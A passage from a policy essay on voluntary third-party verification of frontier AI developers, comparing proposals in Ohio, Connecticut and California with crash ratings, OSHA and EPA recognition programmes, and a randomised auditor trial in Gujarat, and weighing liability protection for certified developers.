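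This doesn't prove that ratings caused the improvement, since carmakers also had new technology and stricter laws. Stronger evidence comes from a test that IIHS introduced in 2012, in which the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a barrier. Carmakers redesigned their cars to pass. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a top rating on the passenger's side.

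Selection can't easily explain that result, because the two sides belong to the same car. The rating led carmakers to improve the side IIHS tested, and they often left the other side weaker until IIHS began rating it too. An AI standard that tested jailbreaks only in English would probably produce models with strong safeguards in English and weaker ones in other languages.

Crash testers choose which car models to rate, without waiting for carmakers to apply, and publish bad results along with good ones, so a company can't hide a weak car by staying out. Under the Ohio and Connecticut schemes, the public would learn much less about developers that never sought verification.

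### Exemplary workplaces

The closest American equivalent to an advanced tier is probably the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began in 1982. The programs recognise worksites whose safety systems exceed OSHA's standards. Member sites are exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA still inspects them after deaths, serious injuries or complaints. By 2008 there were 2,174 member sites.

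GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) shows that members' low injury rates are weak evidence that the programmes work. Members reported rates about half the average for their industries, which led OSHA officials to consider the programmes a success. But a site needed a below-average injury rate to join, so members would look safer than other sites even if joining changed nothing. OSHA had never compared their rates with those of similar sites outside the programmes. Its one attempt at an evaluation was a questionnaire that only 34% of members completed.

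The reported rates were also unreliable. GAO compared them with what OSHA staff found on visits, and they differed at 35% of the sampled sites for which it had data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries, so rewarding sites for low rates can make the reported rates less reliable.

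Members often stayed in the program after they stopped qualifying. In 2007, 12% of member sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites remain until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal incidents. Another site stayed in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death.

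A death is a good reason to look again at a site's safety system, though it doesn't prove that the system is bad. OSHA had mixed incentives to re-examine sites, because it gave its regional offices targets for recruiting new ones (279 in total for 2008) but set no goals for how well the programmes should perform.

OSHA continued to defend its Voluntary Protection Programs. Barab (2012) told Congress that agency leaders had been extremely impressed by the sites they visited, many of which had safety systems more rigorous than the law required. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that membership made the sites safer. *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), a report by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, still found that OSHA lacked sufficient controls to ensure that members remained exemplary.

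### Factories that liked recognition

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled its Performance Track programme on VPP. From 2000 to 2009, it admitted 783 factories and other facilities that had good compliance records and set themselves goals beyond what the law required. In return, they got publicity, fewer routine inspections and somewhat less paperwork.

For *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash interviewed managers at five pairs of similar facilities, each pair made up of one Performance Track member and one non-member. They found no significant difference in environmental performance between the two groups. Managers at member facilities cared more about recognition and relations with regulators and local groups. Managers at non-member facilities cared about obeying the law and avoiding accidents but saw little value in joining a programme.

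Coglianese and Nash then sent a survey to 3,346 facilities and received 678 completed replies. On a five-point scale of importance, applicants rated recognition as a top performer at 4.19, compared with 3.58 for facilities that had never applied. Both groups rated exemption from inspections at about 3.2. Of the applicants, 75% belonged to other voluntary programmes, compared with 31% of the facilities that had never applied. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the programme had attracted "extroverts", which weren't necessarily the best performers.

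The study had a small sample of five pairs, only 33% of applicants and 21% of the others answered the survey, and facilities described their own behaviour. Applicants did report going beyond the law in more areas. The study did not show that members were better, but it does not rule that out. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* judged the programme a mixed success.

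VPP screened for low injury rates, so its members were probably already somewhat safer than average, while Performance Track seems to have selected mostly for companies that were keen on public relations. We can therefore learn almost nothing about either programme's effect by comparing members with non-members. A proper test would compare similar companies before and after some of them joined, or admit applicants at random.

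Larger rewards may not attract more companies to voluntary programmes. Coglianese and Nash found that EPA programmes with bigger rewards had fewer members. Nearly 1,300 companies joined one that asked them to cut releases of 17 chemicals, but only about 50 joined one that offered exemptions from regulations. When an agency offers something valuable, critics watch more closely, so the agency tightens its entry rules and adds paperwork, which puts companies off. The EPA's Performance Track programme had 547 members when it ended, less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 facilities with environmental permits.

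### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

How well a higher standard works also depends on who checks compliance. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where the law required many polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories. They left about half under the existing system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with several changes:

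- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

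Pollution from the factories also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the researchers assigned factories at random, selection can't explain the difference. But they tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

### Who should choose the AI verifier?

The old system in Gujarat resembles most of the American proposals for AI. Ohio's Attorney General would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, and Connecticut requires verifiers to be independent, but neither text stops a developer from choosing and paying its verifier. California bars payment that depends on the result, but a verifier is still tempted to go easy on a client that might hire it again.

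The temptation may be stronger in AI than in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. An assessor with three equally paying clients loses a third of its income if one leaves, and replacing that client is hard because there are only a few frontier developers.

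A legislature could copy much of the Gujarat design by having the state collect a fee from each developer, assign the verifier and pay the verifier from a common fund. Random assignment would be less useful with two or three qualified verifiers than with dozens, but the developer still could not choose the most lenient one.

Back-checks would also be fairly cheap, because even a small second test would catch a large error fairly reliably. Suppose a verifier reports that testers got dangerous help from a model in 0.4% of attempts, but the true rate is 4.5%. If a second team repeats 100 randomly chosen attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 83% chance of getting dangerous help at least three times. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the verifier's figure were right.

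But an AI back-check is harder to interpret than a second reading from the same chimney, because the second team may be more skilled or the developer may have changed the model in between. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that designing evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult. Even an honest verifier can therefore be wrong about an AI model. Fixing the incentives in Gujarat worked partly because honest auditors already knew how to measure particulates.

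IIHS buys most of the cars it crash-tests from dealers, so carmakers can't easily send it a specially prepared one. AI verifiers could likewise do some of their testing through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those from the version the developer gave them.

### Should a certificate protect developers in court?

Supporters of liability protection reasonably argue that a verifier can require a fix before anyone gets hurt. Lawsuits happen after the harm, take years and depend on judges and juries who rarely know much about AI. They also deter catastrophes poorly, because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. If developers accept continuous outside checks to get a certificate, the public might be safer even though victims find it harder to sue.

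Protection may also make developers more open. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to write down its worries about a model, since a plaintiff could use the document against it. Ohio's bill would encourage disclosure, because a verified developer that hid a known risk could lose the presumption.

The argument against protection is that it weakens developers' incentive to look for unknown risks. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million searching for a flaw it has no specific reason to suspect. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, in which case it would cause $200 million of injuries. The search would let the developer find and fix it, preventing $20 million of injuries on average. A developer that has to pay for the injuries should search. Under Ohio's presumption, a developer that was merely careless in not knowing about the flaw would probably keep its protection, so it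 could save $5 million by not searching.

The verifier could require the search, and the developer would still care about its reputation. But the protection then depends on how good the verifier is, and Ohio's bill would allow the payment system that failed in Gujarat. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal documents, so if an inaccurate certificate also blocks lawsuits, it removes one way of discovering the error.

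Protection from lawsuits isn't always necessary to change an industry. Crash ratings changed the car industry without it, and the law under which NHTSA sets car safety standards expressly preserves liability for carmakers that comply with those standards.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear reactor operators owe after an accident. In return, operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together now provide about $16 billion for victims. In a major accident, victims generally don't have to prove that the operator was careless. Ohio's bill would protect AI developers without setting aside money for the people they might hurt.

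Connecticut's approach is therefore a better place to start. A developer that meets a demanding standard gets some credit in court, but an injured person can still argue that the test was too easy or the verifier too lenient. If random back-checks later showed that the certificates were accurate, a state could offer stronger protection and require developers to fund compensation in exchange.

### A handful of developers

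These results apply only partly to frontier AI. One clear advantage of having few companies is that a voluntary standard would cover most of the leading developers if three of five adopted it, whereas Performance Track could never transform American industry with a few hundred members. Frontier developers also watch each other closely, so a public result might embarrass one of them more than a low rating embarrasses one factory among thousands.

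But five developers are too few for a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat. If certified developers have fewer incidents, the cause could be the certificate, their existing caution or luck. Catastrophes are too rare to settle the question, but researchers could still randomise parts of the verification process, such as which verifier tests a model or which results a second team checks.

A regulator might also find it hard to expel a member. Even with about 2,000 members in its programmes, OSHA kept sites where deaths had occurred. In an AI programme with only four members, expelling one might suggest that the whole scheme had failed.

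Companies also gain less from preventing the most serious harms, because customers have less reason to pay for it. A car with a high crash rating mainly protects the people who buy it, while a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects strangers. Europe's crash-testing programme, Euro NCAP, had a similar problem with pedestrian safety. Carmakers were slow to improve on its separate pedestrian rating, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall star rating. An AI rating could likewise combine protection against catastrophes with the reliability and security that customers already want. A model that did badly on either could be denied a top rating.

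Even then, the most careless developer could stay out or accept a bad rating. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 2% chance. If the first four join a voluntary scheme and halve their risks, the combined risk falls only from about 2.4% to 2.2%. Persuading the fifth to halve its risk would reduce the combined risk by five times as much, but that developer would have to spend the most on safeguards to earn the certificate.
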